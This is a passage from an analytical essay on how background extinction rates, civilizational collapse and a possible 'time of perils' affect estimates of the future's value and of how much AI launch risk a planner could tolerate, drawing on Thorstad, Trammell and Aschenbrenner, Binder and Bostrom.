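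At a time preference of 0.1%, both questions matter, and so does the length of the delay. In Rodriguez's better case, the delay is 100 to 3,700 years, which leaves between 90% and 2% of the future's value. The original path to industry was slower. The change from foraging to early farming typically took 500 to 2,000 years, the rise of large preindustrial societies about 2,500 more, and the step to industry around 500. If survivors took 5,000 years to repeat these steps, less than 1% of the value would remain.

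### When each recovery is harder than the last

A civilization that recovers can collapse again. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* presents two calculators for this problem. Both use a Markov chain, a model in which humanity moves between conditions and the chance of each move depends only on humanity's current condition. The conditions include preindustrial life, early industry, a dangerous stage with weapons that can destroy civilization, and settlement of several planets. The chain ends in either extinction or settlement of other star systems, which counts as lasting safety in both calculators.

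A smaller version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a civilization in the dangerous stage has a 60% chance of reaching safety, a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of collapse, and that r is 90%. Its chance P of eventually reaching safety is

P = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 × P,

so P is 82%. After a collapse, the chance is 90% of that, or 74%. The collapse therefore costs a tenth as much as extinction, exactly 1 − r. Having to face nuclear and biological dangers again adds nothing to this cost, because a recovered civilization would be in the same position as today's.

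The loss from a collapse is larger if later attempts to reach safety are harder. If every later civilization had only a 30% chance of safety and a 60% chance of collapse, today's chance of eventual safety would be 78%, and the chance after a collapse would be 59%. The loss from a collapse would then be 24% of the loss from extinction, even though r is still 90%.

The calculators give a wide range of costs, depending on who supplies the inputs:

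| Inputs | Chance of reaching the stars from today | After a fall to preindustrial life | Cost of that fall, relative to extinction | Cost of a fall to early industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's early estimate, simple calculator | 52% | 23% | 56% | 48% |
| Author's pessimistic case, full calculator | 38% | 22% | 44% | 35% |
| Author's optimistic case, full calculator | 70% | 59% | 17% | 2% |
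| Denkenberger's estimates, full calculator | 62% | 45% | 27% | 9% |

If the estimated losses from a fall to preindustrial life replace 1 − r, a c of 0.1% adds between 0.017% and 0.056% a year, or about 150 to 490 times the low rate. The substitution is approximate because the calculators measure the chance of settling other star systems, while a growth-risk model adds up welfare over time. Their author says that the inputs are ultimately guesses. The more useful result is that r alone can understate the loss from a collapse when a recovered civilization has worse prospects than today's.

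Arepo gives a reason to expect worse prospects. A civilization with depleted resources would develop more slowly and so spend longer in the dangerous stage. If that stage lasts N years and the yearly chance of collapse is c, the chance of getting through it is (1 − c)^N. Arepo counts the present stage from 1945, so a 120-year stage had 40 years left in 2025. A new civilization would have to survive all 120 years, and depletion would multiply that number:

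| Yearly chance of collapse | Today's civilization | Next one, stage 1.4 times as long | Next one, 4 times as long | Next one, 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 84% | 62% | 15% |
| 0.3% | 87% | 60% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 6% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

At a yearly risk of 0.1%, starting the 120 years again would lower the chance of getting through from 96% to 89%, even without depletion. Most of the reduction in the table comes from the multiplier, which Arepo admits is hard to estimate even to within a factor of ten.

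A reader of *Fruit picking as an existential risk* objected that resource depletion would make it harder to regain modern technology, but not harder to advance after that. The objection is strongest for surface coal, which matters most in the early stages of industry. It is weaker for copper and phosphorus, which an advanced economy still needs.

Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that scrap metal could make rebuilding civilization easier than building it the first time. Arepo replies that much of the world's refined metal would corrode into scattered particles within about 500 years, and that each round of recycling loses more metal. Scrap would therefore help most after a short collapse. Rodriguez's better case doesn't settle the disagreement, because it includes recoveries both much shorter and much longer than 500 years.

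A recovered civilization might also have to decide about AI again. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* leaves out AI as a separate danger, partly because AI is closer to a transition risk than a state risk. If people forgo AI today and later suffer a collapse, their descendants might still build it. If they were certain to build it, with a 10% chance of extinction, an r of 90% would fall to 81%, and the added rate would almost double, from 0.01% to 0.019% a year. This danger belongs in the effective background rate, because deciding against AI today wouldn't remove it.

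### Whether a model can leave collapse out

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that common estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are far too high. It gives three reasons for modelling every existential catastrophe as extinction. Many of the estimates it criticizes make the same simplification, and Thorstad doesn't want to seem to win the argument by changing it. This is fair in a critique, but it doesn't help someone choose a new rate.

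Thorstad also says that, on many views, little value remains after a catastrophe that permanently limits humanity without killing everyone. If so, a modeller can treat such a catastrophe as extinction, but still needs to include its probability by adding c(1 − r). Leaving the term out would mean assuming either that these collapses never happen or that they destroy no value, and Thorstad's reason supports neither assumption.

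The remaining reason for leaving out other catastrophes is that they make models much more complicated. The full calculator in *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* does need around 65 inputs, but the basic adjustment needs only the collapse rate c and the recovery probability r. Leaving out collapses also works only if the borrowed probabilities exclude recoverable ones. Thorstad cites Martin Rees's even odds of civilizational collapse this century alongside Ord's one in six as evidence that many people put existential risk very high. Rees's figure would add about 0.7% a year to the effective background rate if civilization never recovered from a collapse, but only about 0.07% with r at 90%.

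## Choosing whether the rate stays constant, falls or rises

Most of the calculations so far assume that h never changes. For a planner with no time preference, what happens to h later can matter far more than its level today. At the high rate forever, humanity can expect to last about 550 years. If the rate is high for one century and low ever after, the figure is about 725,000 years, because humanity has a five-in-six chance of getting through the century and can then expect another 870,000 years. The effective horizons for several paths, in years, are:

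| Path of the rate | No time preference | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High forever | 550 | 350 | 46 |
| High for 1,000 years, then low | 141,000 | 390 | 46 |
| High for 100 years, then low | 725,000 | 840 | 46 |
| Low for 100 years, then high | 650 | 420 | 49 |
| Low forever | 870,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

A low rate today adds little to humanity's expected survival time unless the rate stays low. A century at the low rate followed by the high rate forever adds only 100 years. A steady rise is nearly as bad, because if the low rate doubled every century, humanity could expect to last about 1,200 years.

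A constant non-AI extinction rate is good enough at a time preference of 2%, so whether the rate falls or rises matters only to planners who are much more patient.

### What it is worth to make one century safer

Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed a simple model of the value of reducing extinction risk, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended. Each century of human life has the same value v, and in each century humanity dies out with the same probability r. The future is then worth

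v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, this comes to four centuries' worth of value. If r is 0.1%, it comes to 999.

Suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f·r. Surviving it brings the century itself, worth v, and everything after it, worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The gain is therefore

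f·r × v/r = f·v,

and r has dropped out. Halving a 20% risk gives humanity an extra ten percentage points' chance of a future worth five centuries. Halving a 2% risk gives it one extra point's chance of a future worth fifty. Both are worth half a century, and even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century.

It would be easy to conclude that the background rate has no bearing on decisions about AI, but r cancels only when the reduction is a fraction of the total risk. A growth-risk model usually has a separate, one-off AI risk p, whose size doesn't depend on r. Averting it raises the chance of survival by p, so it is worth about

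p·v/r,

which shrinks as the background rate rises. Averting a 5% AI risk adds about 27 expected years at the high rate, 55 at the middle rate and 43,500 at the low rate.

The r in this formula should exclude AI risk if humanity faces that risk only once. With Ord's non-AI risk of 8.7% per century, averting a one-off 10% AI risk is worth about 1.15 centuries. Using Ord's combined risk of 17.8%, which includes AI, would give only 0.56 centuries.

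### When later centuries are worth more

The value of a century may grow, since there may be more people in it and they may live better. A later version of Thorstad's paper, *High risk, low reward*, works out what this does to the result. Under linear growth the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, under quadratic growth 100 times and under cubic growth 1,000 times. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth these multiples of v:

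| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

With growth, the extinction rate r no longer cancels out, and it matters more when growth is faster. It matters even more for a separate AI risk. Averting that risk is worth p·v/r² under linear growth, compared with p·v/r without growth, so the result at the low rate goes from over a thousand times the result at the high rate to more than 2 million times.

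Cubic growth requires something like settlers spreading out from Earth in every direction and filling each region they reach. Thorstad considers that unlikely to start soon, and thinks exponential growth in value is even less plausible. Income growth of 2.1% a year, continued for 110 centuries, would give each person more than 10^100 dollars a year.

In a growth-risk model with γ above 1, each person's utility has a ceiling, so value can't grow forever unless the population does. Demographers now expect the population to decline. Thorstad cites a projection that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Most of the future's value would then come within a few centuries, and measuring the horizon in years would greatly overstate the benefit of a low h.

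### Thorstad's "mistakes" about cumulative and background risk

Thorstad finds three mistakes in well-known estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk. One is neglecting falling populations, and the other two concern h more directly.

Nick Bostrom supposed in 2013 that Earth might support a billion people at a time for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. He concluded that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that the risk being cut must be the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, which people today can hardly control. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be about two in a million. The low rate is roughly 60 times higher than that. If the risk were 20% in every century, the expected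 number of future lives in Bostrom's example would fall from 10^16 to 4 billion.

It is a mistake to ignore background risk by valuing the removal of one danger as if no others existed. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut biological extinction risk by 1%, and assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on for a million years. Under their power-law estimates of the risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme reduces the risk for only one century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000.

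That 20% comes from estimates that include AI. If AI is a one-off danger and the other risks total 8.7% per century, the last range falls to between $15,500 and $43,500. Thorstad is right to make this kind of correction, but its size depends on which dangers recur.

It also leads to what Thorstad calls a dialectical flip. People who want more spending on extinction risk tend to stress how dangerous the world is, and their opponents tend to play the danger down. If the danger is permanent, each side's claim supports the other's position. A higher background rate makes averting any one catastrophe less valuable, because another will probably follow soon.

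### How a short dangerous period changes the result

The way out for someone who thinks that present risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable is the time of perils, the hypothesis that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries and much lower afterwards, and that V is the value of the safe future. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

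f·v[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f·r(1 − r)^(N−1)·V.

The first part can't exceed v. The second can be huge, but it shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer. *High risk, low reward* gives results for a risk of 20% per century that eventually drops to 0.01%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries, 27 if it lasts for ten, and only 0.1 if it lasts for fifty. Humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty such centuries, so the safe future adds little to the value.

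A time of perils has the same effect on the value of averting a separate AI risk. If the extinction rate stays at the high rate forever, averting a 5% AI risk is worth 27 years. If the rate falls to the low one after a century, averting that risk is worth about 36,000 years.

### Reasons to expect a fall

People who think that risk is high today usually argue that technology has given humanity new ways to destroy itself. Thorstad points out that future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain what will cause the fall.

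Settling other planets could lower the extinction rate. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought every civilization that survives must do this, since a disaster on one planet would spare the others. Thorstad replies that it helps mainly against natural disasters, which make up very little of the risk in Ord's table. People who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to Mars too. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but it will be many millennia before they exist.

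This reply is strong for the middle and high rates, which consist almost entirely of human-made danger, but weak for the low rate, where h includes only natural disasters and settlement could remove most of it. Thorstad may also be too quick to dismiss Mars as a refuge from disease. A journey of several months would act as a quarantine against most infections, and a self-sufficient colony would be more isolated than any island on Earth. But no such colony exists, and nobody knows how long one would take to build.

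The rate might also fall if humanity grows wiser. Sagan blamed the danger on humanity's power growing faster than its wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will mature as a person does, becoming more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad thinks this account lacks detail and examines two of the virtues, unity and patience. A country with 5% of the world's population already has a stake in 5% of the harm from extinction, so uniting all countries could make its government at most twenty times as concerned. Governments can also become only so patient, because voters would probably reject one much more patient than they are.

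A factor of twenty wouldn't make reducing extinction risk astronomically valuable, but it would matter a lot in a growth-risk model. If twenty times the concern led to a twentieth of the risk, the high rate would fall to about 1 in 11,000 per year, and the expected future would lengthen from 550 to 11,000 years. No one knows whether risk would fall in proportion to concern.

Protective AI is the one proposed reason for a falling rate that Thorstad doesn't answer. In a footnote, he mentions Bostrom's suggestion that AI might put civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every extinction risk, but he sets it aside as too complicated for the paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism* relies on this possibility, arguing that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all its rivals might neutralize the other dangers for good.

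In a growth-risk model, it matters a great deal whether AI causes the fall in the extinction rate, h. If wisdom, wealth or settlement lowers h, it also falls without AI, though perhaps later. If only AI can lower h, it stays high on the path where people forgo AI, and the fall counts as a benefit of developing AI. A modeller who believes in a time of perils therefore has to say what ends it before deciding which path gets the lower rate.

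### How likely a lasting fall has to be

*Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a 5 to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that the figure was a subjective judgment but that 0.5% seemed too low.

Suppose that humanity will either move to the low extinction rate very soon or stay at the high rate forever. With no time preference, the expected length of the future is then almost proportional to the probability of the move. It is about 4,900 years if the probability is 0.5%, 44,000 years if it is 5% and 435,000 years if it is 50%.

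For this planner, the possibility of a fall in the extinction rate contributes more than half of the expected value of the future unless its probability is below about 1 in 1,600. Thorstad's objections give good reasons to doubt each route to safety, but they don't come close to showing that the chance of any route working is that low, particularly since Thorstad leaves out AI. They do show that nobody has good evidence for putting the probability of a fall at 5% rather than 0.5%, and this tenfold uncertainty makes the value of the future uncertain by about the same factor.

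### When wealth buys safety

The best-developed argument for a time of perils comes from economics. In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world where the yearly extinction risk depends only on the level of technology. Some technologies add to the risk and others reduce it, so it may rise or fall as technology advances.

If a graph shows the yearly risk at each date, the cumulative risk is the area under the curve, and the chance of surviving forever is

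e^(−area).

Humanity has a chance of avoiding extinction altogether only if the area under the curve of the extinction rate over time is finite, so the rate has to fall towards zero fast enough. If the high rate halved every century, the area would be 0.26 and that chance would be 77%. If the rate fell only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed, the area would grow without limit and extinction would eventually be certain.

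Stagnation at any positive risk also makes extinction certain eventually, because the yearly risk stays constant along with technology and the area under the risk curve grows without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 state. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of biotechnology again. If such setbacks kept happening, one of these periods would presumably end in extinction.

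Faster progress helps in this model because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. It compresses the curve of extinction risk over time, so the area under the curve, which determines the chance of ever going extinct, shrinks even if the risk rises for a while. If that area is infinite, extinction is eventually certain with or without a temporary speed-up, although at a low rate it may be hundreds of thousands of years away.

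Nothing so far explains why the risk should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up consumption for safety, by banning a risky process or paying to detect pandemics, for example. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, the yearly risk is

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β,

where δ̄, α and β are constants. More technology means more risk, and a lower x means less. They assume that β is larger than α, so that people could reduce the risk just by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety.

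While people are poor, an extra dollar of consumption matters a lot to them and they value the future less, so they accept every new technology and extinction risk rises. Once they are rich enough, survival matters more to them and extra consumption matters little, so they give up a growing share of consumption for safety and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found the same pattern in pollution.

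How fast the risk falls depends on γ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, the risk eventually falls at a steady percentage rate and humanity may survive indefinitely. If γ equals 1, the risk falls only in proportion to 1/t, and if γ is below 1, it levels off above zero. Extinction is certain in both of these cases, because people still value extra consumption too much to give up enough of it for complete safety.

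Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ at 1.5, growth and time preference both at 2%, and a yearly risk of about 0.1% today. The risk rises for about 25 more years and peaks close to the high rate of 0.18%. In the long run it falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. Humanity's chance of surviving in this example is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by 0.7 percentage points.

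These numbers show that a time of perils is possible, but they aren't evidence that humanity is in one. The 0.1% comes from the *Stern Review* and covers every human-made danger, including AI, so a modeller shouldn't use it as h. The authors picked some of the other values to make the graph clear.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat natural risk as unavoidable and include it in ρ rather than in the curve. They ignore the possibility that technology might reduce it. They use "survival" to mean avoiding every human-made catastrophe until a natural one comes. If the low rate is the true natural rate, a 65% chance of survival gives an expected future of about 565,000 years.

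### Whether real societies would buy the safety

Aschenbrenner wrote an earlier version of this model alone in 2020. Thorstad calls it one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but raises three objections. First, consumption causes the risk in that version, while most people who worry about extinction blame technology. Second, safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth would also let someone steer one towards it. Third, the risk falls only if societies spend the optimal amount on safety, which they probably won't, because every country gains from extinction prevention whether or not it pays, so each would prefer that others pay.

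Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the 2024 model is robust to Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft, and it does make the risk depend directly on technology. But it still assumes that people can always buy safety without consuming less than before. They accept that the objection about spending still applies, since bad enough policy could reverse their result. They also accept that if the danger comes from *developing* technologies rather than from having them, stopping altogether is the safest course, and the effect of going faster is unclear.

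People could give up advanced AI without stopping all progress. In most growth-risk models, growth would continue at 2% a year, so the risk could still rise and then fall in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's framework. But if technology grew more slowly, as a power of time, t^k, then with the values in their example humanity would have no chance of lasting survival unless k were above 5.

### How results change across different paths

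A modeller can set a different rate for each year. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the Ord, Adamczewski and Thorstad model to allow this, and to let a safety measure last for any length of time. In one worked example, the risk is 0.22% a year for a century (20% over the century) and 0.01% a year after that. If the world can last at most 10,000 years, its expected future is about 5,100 years. Halving the risk for the first five years adds 28.6 years to that.

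The report also compares four paths of risk. One is constant, one has a single time of perils, and one has two dangerous periods with a quiet era between them. In the last, the risk declines gradually to a floor. The table shows how much more a small five-year cut in risk is worth on each of the other paths than on the constant one:

| Path of the risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Growth to a ceiling |
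|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One time of perils | 18 times | 330 times | 7,300 times | 160,000 times | 48 times |
| Two dangerous periods | 15 times | 270 times | 5,900 times | 130,000 times | 39 times |
| Gradual decline | 1.05 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |

Adding a second dangerous period reduces the value by only about a fifth. Muñoz Morán suggests that such a period could come when humanity has to escape a dying sun or meets hostile aliens. Someone who doubts that humanity will be safe forever after this century can therefore keep most of the benefit of assuming a time of perils, provided the later danger is also brief.

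With Muñoz Morán's settings, the gradual decline is worth hardly more than a constant risk because it lengthens the future very little. A modeller who assumes that the risk will fall therefore has to specify how fast it falls and the level at which it stops falling.

The last column is probably the best guide for growth-risk models with γ above 1, where welfare per person grows towards a limit. In that column, the time of perils still multiplies the result by nearly 50. All these multiples depend on the settings, and Muñoz Morán advises rerunning the code for other assumptions instead of adjusting the published figures by eye.

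### Averaging over rates that might be true

When a modeller doesn't know the rate, using the average of the candidate rates as a constant understates the expected value of the future. As in the estimates for nuclear war, this is because if the true rate is low, it stays low year after year.

Suppose that the low and high rates are equally likely and that whichever is true will last forever. The expected future is then about 435,000 years, the average of 870,000 years at the low rate and 550 years at the high rate. Using the average rate of 0.09% a year, which is about the same as the middle rate, would give an expected future of only 1,100 years.

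| Pure time preference (ρ) | Horizon at the average rate | Average of the two horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 years | 435,000 years |
| 0.1% | 520 years | 680 years |
| 2% | 47.8 years | 47.9 years |

Survival is evidence that the rate is low. At the start, the chance of extinction in the next year is 0.09%. If humanity is still alive after 1,000 years, the probability of the low rate has risen to 86%, and the yearly chance of extinction has fallen to about 0.025%. After 5,000 years it is about 1 in 740,000. Uncertainty about a constant rate therefore has the same effect in a model as a rate that falls over time, even though the true rate never changes. To include this uncertainty, a modeller can replace the survival chance e^(−ht) with its average over the possible values of h, each weighted by its probability.

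*Extinction risk and longtermism* applies this idea to Stern's 0.1% and to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally plausible, the average horizon is 5,500 years. A constant rate of 0.018% gives the same horizon, and that rate is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

The lowest rate still strongly affects the average horizon when it is unlikely. With a 99% chance of the high rate and a 1% chance of the low one, the average horizon is about 9,200 years, and 94% of it comes from the low rate. A 1% chance of a still lower rate, 1 in 87 million per year, would by itself add 870,000 years. With no time preference, the result can therefore depend almost entirely on the least likely rate, so the modeller needs to give evidence for that rate and for its probability.

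## Calculating how much AI risk the rate makes tolerable

Whichever rate a modeller settles on, its effect on a decision about AI depends mostly on whether AI would change it. A short formula for the tolerable AI risk, p*, shows why. Suppose a year of human life is worth u₀ without AI and u₁ after a successful launch, and the background extinction rate is h₀ without AI and h₁ with it, all constant. Without AI, the future is worth u₀/(ρ+h₀). A launch that kills everyone with probability p gives a future worth (1−p)·u₁/(ρ+h₁). The planner is indifferent when these are equal, so

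p* = 1 − (u₀/u₁) · (ρ+h₁)/(ρ+h₀).

The first ratio measures how much better AI makes each year, and the second measures how much AI lengthens the effective horizon. For a planner with ρ at 0.1%, making every year 10% better justifies a 9% risk, and removing the middle rate justifies 47%. Doing both justifies 52%, less than the sum of 56%, because the ratios multiply.

### If AI leaves the rate unchanged

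When h₁ equals h₀, the second ratio is 1 and h cancels, as it does in Jones's simplest model. An AI that doubled the value of every year would justify a 50% risk whether humanity could expect another 550 years or another 870,000.

Doubling utility may be impossible, though. If γ is 2 and a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, today's utility is 6 and can't exceed 7 however much consumption grows. Even if the alternative were permanent stagnation, unlimited wealth would then justify a risk of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%.

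Growth ends the cancellation because welfare is no longer constant. Let consumption grow at 10% a year with AI and 2% without it, and write R for ρ+h. Under log utility, a year of life t years from now is worth 6 + gt, which sums to 6/R + g/R² over the whole future. The tolerable risk is then

p* = 0.08/(0.1 + 6R).

At γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7 − e^(−gt), which sums to 7/R − 1/(R+g). The results are:

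| Utility | Time preference (ρ) | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1% | 75% | 72% | 68% |
| γ = 2 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Log | 2% | 36.4% | 35.5% | 34.6% |
| γ = 2 | 2% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

As in Growiec and Prettner's model, a higher background rate lowers the tolerable risk under log utility and raises it when utility has a ceiling. The effects differ because the benefits of faster growth arrive at different times. Under log utility, the gap in yearly welfare between the two paths widens forever, and after 75 years it is as large as the value of a year of life today. Much of AI's benefit therefore lies in the distant future, and a higher background rate makes it less likely that anyone will be alive to enjoy it.

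At γ = 2, both paths approach the same ceiling. The gap between them peaks after about 20 years and has nearly vanished after 200. Added up over all time, faster growth is worth slightly less than six years of life at the ceiling, however long humanity lasts. The possible loss is the whole future, which is shorter in expectation when h is higher. A planner with a horizon of 1,000 years would accept about a 0.6% chance of losing that future in exchange for this gain, and one with a horizon of 350 years would accept nearly three times that chance.

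The utility function affects p* far more than h does here, which agrees with the summary of Jones's results in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). At a time preference of 0.1%, switching the utility function changes p* by a factor of 50 to 140, while moving h from the low rate to the high one changes it by less than a factor of 3.

### If AI removes the rate

Now suppose AI makes nobody richer but ends every other extinction risk. With u₁ = u₀ and h₁ = 0, the formula becomes

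p* = h/(ρ+h),

which is the share of the total discount rate that comes from extinction.

| Time preference (ρ) | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 47% | 65% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 8% | 15% |
| 2% | 0.006% | 4% | 8% |
| 3% | 0.004% | 3% | 6% |

Here the non-AI extinction rate, h, matters even at ordinary discount rates. At a ρ of 2%, the three values of h give effective horizons within 9% of one another, but the tolerable AI risk, p*, differs about 1,450-fold. h hardly changes the horizon because it is a small part of the discount rate, but it strongly affects p* because AI's entire benefit in this case comes from lowering h.

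This can reverse a decision. Take ρ = 2% and treat the tournament specialists' 3% for AI as the risk of a launch. The planner would go ahead at the middle and high rates and refuse at the low one. The superforecasters' 0.38% leads to the same three choices, while Ord's 10% is too high at all three rates. (The real launch risk would be higher than any of these figures, since each allows for the possibility that nobody builds such an AI in time.)

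With no time preference, the formula gives a tolerable risk of 100% for any positive h, because removing all extinction risk makes the future infinite. Even if AI lowered the extinction rate only from the middle value to the low one, the planner would accept a 99.9% chance of killing everyone. Few people would agree to that, and the planner could do much better by launching later, when AI is safer.

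### If people can wait

Binder published a model of this choice in 2021, and Bostrom describes it as "minimalist". A successful launch makes humanity safe for good, a failed one kills everyone, and the planner wants only to maximize the chance of reaching safety. If ε(t) is the risk of a launch in year t, that chance is

e^(−ht) · (1 − ε(t)).

Waiting a little longer reduces the launch risk. It also exposes humanity to h, which costs something only in the futures where the launch would have succeeded. The best moment comes when the two effects balance, so that the yearly fall in launch risk equals h(1−ε). If safety research lowers the risk at a steady rate λ, that fall is λε, and the planner should launch once the risk is down to

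ε* = h/(h+λ).

| Rate of safety progress (λ) | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.01% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% a year | 0.001% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 100% a year | 0.0001% | 0.09% | 0.18% |

The last row is close to the scenario in Gan, where a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. This is equivalent to a λ of 103%, which reduces the danger by about 64% over a year. Gan fitted this number to another group's judgments about AI risk, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

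So at the middle rate, with λ at 10% and no time preference, the option to wait cuts the tolerable risk from nearly 100% to 0.9%. The figures for the case where AI removes the rate apply only if this is humanity's last chance to launch, or if waiting would not make AI any safer.

If the risk starts at 10% and λ is 10%, the planner would wait 17 years at the high rate, 24 at the middle rate and 91 at the low rate. These waits would give humanity a 95%, 97% and 99.99% chance of reaching safety, compared with 90% for an immediate launch. The planner still launches eventually at any positive h, because a world that waits forever is certain to die out.

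Binder's rule ignores time preference, but it is easy to add. If life is equally good before and after the launch and AI removes h, the threshold becomes

ε* = h/(ρ+h+λ).

Setting λ to zero gives the earlier formula, h/(ρ+h), and setting ρ to zero gives Binder's. With λ at 10%, raising ρ from zero to 2% lowers the threshold at the middle rate only from 0.9% to 0.7%. The threshold then depends much more on how fast safety research progresses than on the discount rate.

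The shape of that progress matters too. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research removes about one percentage point. It compares this with 0.003% a year from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage, about 300 times less, and concludes that on those dangers alone humanity could wait 1,000 years. (That would cost about three percentage points in all, which isn't trivial.)

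Adding the rest of Ord's non-AI dangers raises the yearly risk from waiting to the middle rate, which is still only an eleventh of the benefit. With progress this steady, a planner would wait the full 50 years at all three rates. Under Binder's assumption, the benefit of each extra year shrinks as AI risk falls, so the planner stops waiting earlier. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also predicts diminishing returns at some point, which would make the length of the wait depend on h again.

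Its argument for hurrying is that superintelligence might arrive before other dangerous technologies and protect people from them. Those are transition risks, so the best time to launch AI depends on when the other technologies arrive. Suppose one of them brings an 8% chance of extinction, which AI could prevent, and AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If the technology is more than about 18 years away, AI risk will be below 8% by then, and the best plan is to launch AI just before it arrives. If it is closer than that, it is better to live through it and launch AI afterwards. Slowing down the dangerous technology would be better still.

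Binder's rule also yields different results depending on who applies it. A government that fears for its own survival will replace h with its own chance of being destroyed. If it estimates a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war, and λ is 10%, it will launch at a risk of 9%, about ten times the risk that is best for humanity at the middle rate.

In the model, sharing a safety technique that cuts AI risk from 12% to 5% helps, even though it would persuade this government to launch at once when humanity would do better to wait. Without the technique, the government would have launched about three years later, at 9% risk. Sharing it does harm only if the government would never have launched otherwise, or if someone more patient would have launched first.

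Competition can remove even the government's caution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe hurts every competitor equally, whoever causes it. The risk therefore doesn't affect any competitor's decision about when to deploy, and a worse catastrophe would not slow the race. The thresholds above are a guide for someone who can control the launch date, and perhaps no single competitor can.

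### If only people alive today count

Bostrom asks what would be best for the people who already exist. Their main danger is ordinary death, so the model uses individual mortality where Binder uses extinction. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life, launching at once beats never launching when the risk is below

1 − (q₀/q₁) · (m₁/m₀).

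This is the formula for p* with ρ at zero and death rates in place of extinction rates. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which makes m₀ 2.5% a year. He also assumes that AI could lower mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to 1,400 years. The cut-off is then 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33%.

Bostrom also allows for waiting. With AI risk falling at a rate λ, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

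(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ),

which becomes Binder's rule if m₁ is zero and h replaces m₀. At λ = 10%, the threshold is 19%. Adding the high extinction rate to m₀ raises it only to 21%, and the low rate makes no visible difference, since 2.5% is about 14 times the high rate and more than 20,000 times the low one. Anyone using this model can ignore the dispute over h.

Bostrom's formula mostly gives short delays. With an initial risk of 50%, it gives an immediate launch if safety research removes 1% of the risk each year, a wait of about nine years if it removes 10%, and less than two years if it removes 90%. This is because very slow progress removes too little risk to justify waiting, while very fast progress soon removes most of it. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system they could deploy, because they can then study the actual system. He therefore favours moving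 quickly to that point and pausing briefly there.

An annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for decisions about the next few years. Holding it constant gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but puts too many deaths early. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the highest tolerable AI risk for launching now is about 7% rather than 19%, although it would rise as today's population aged. Healthy 20-year-olds already have a death rate as low as the one Bostrom expects AI to achieve, so on this measure they gain nothing from an early launch until they are older.

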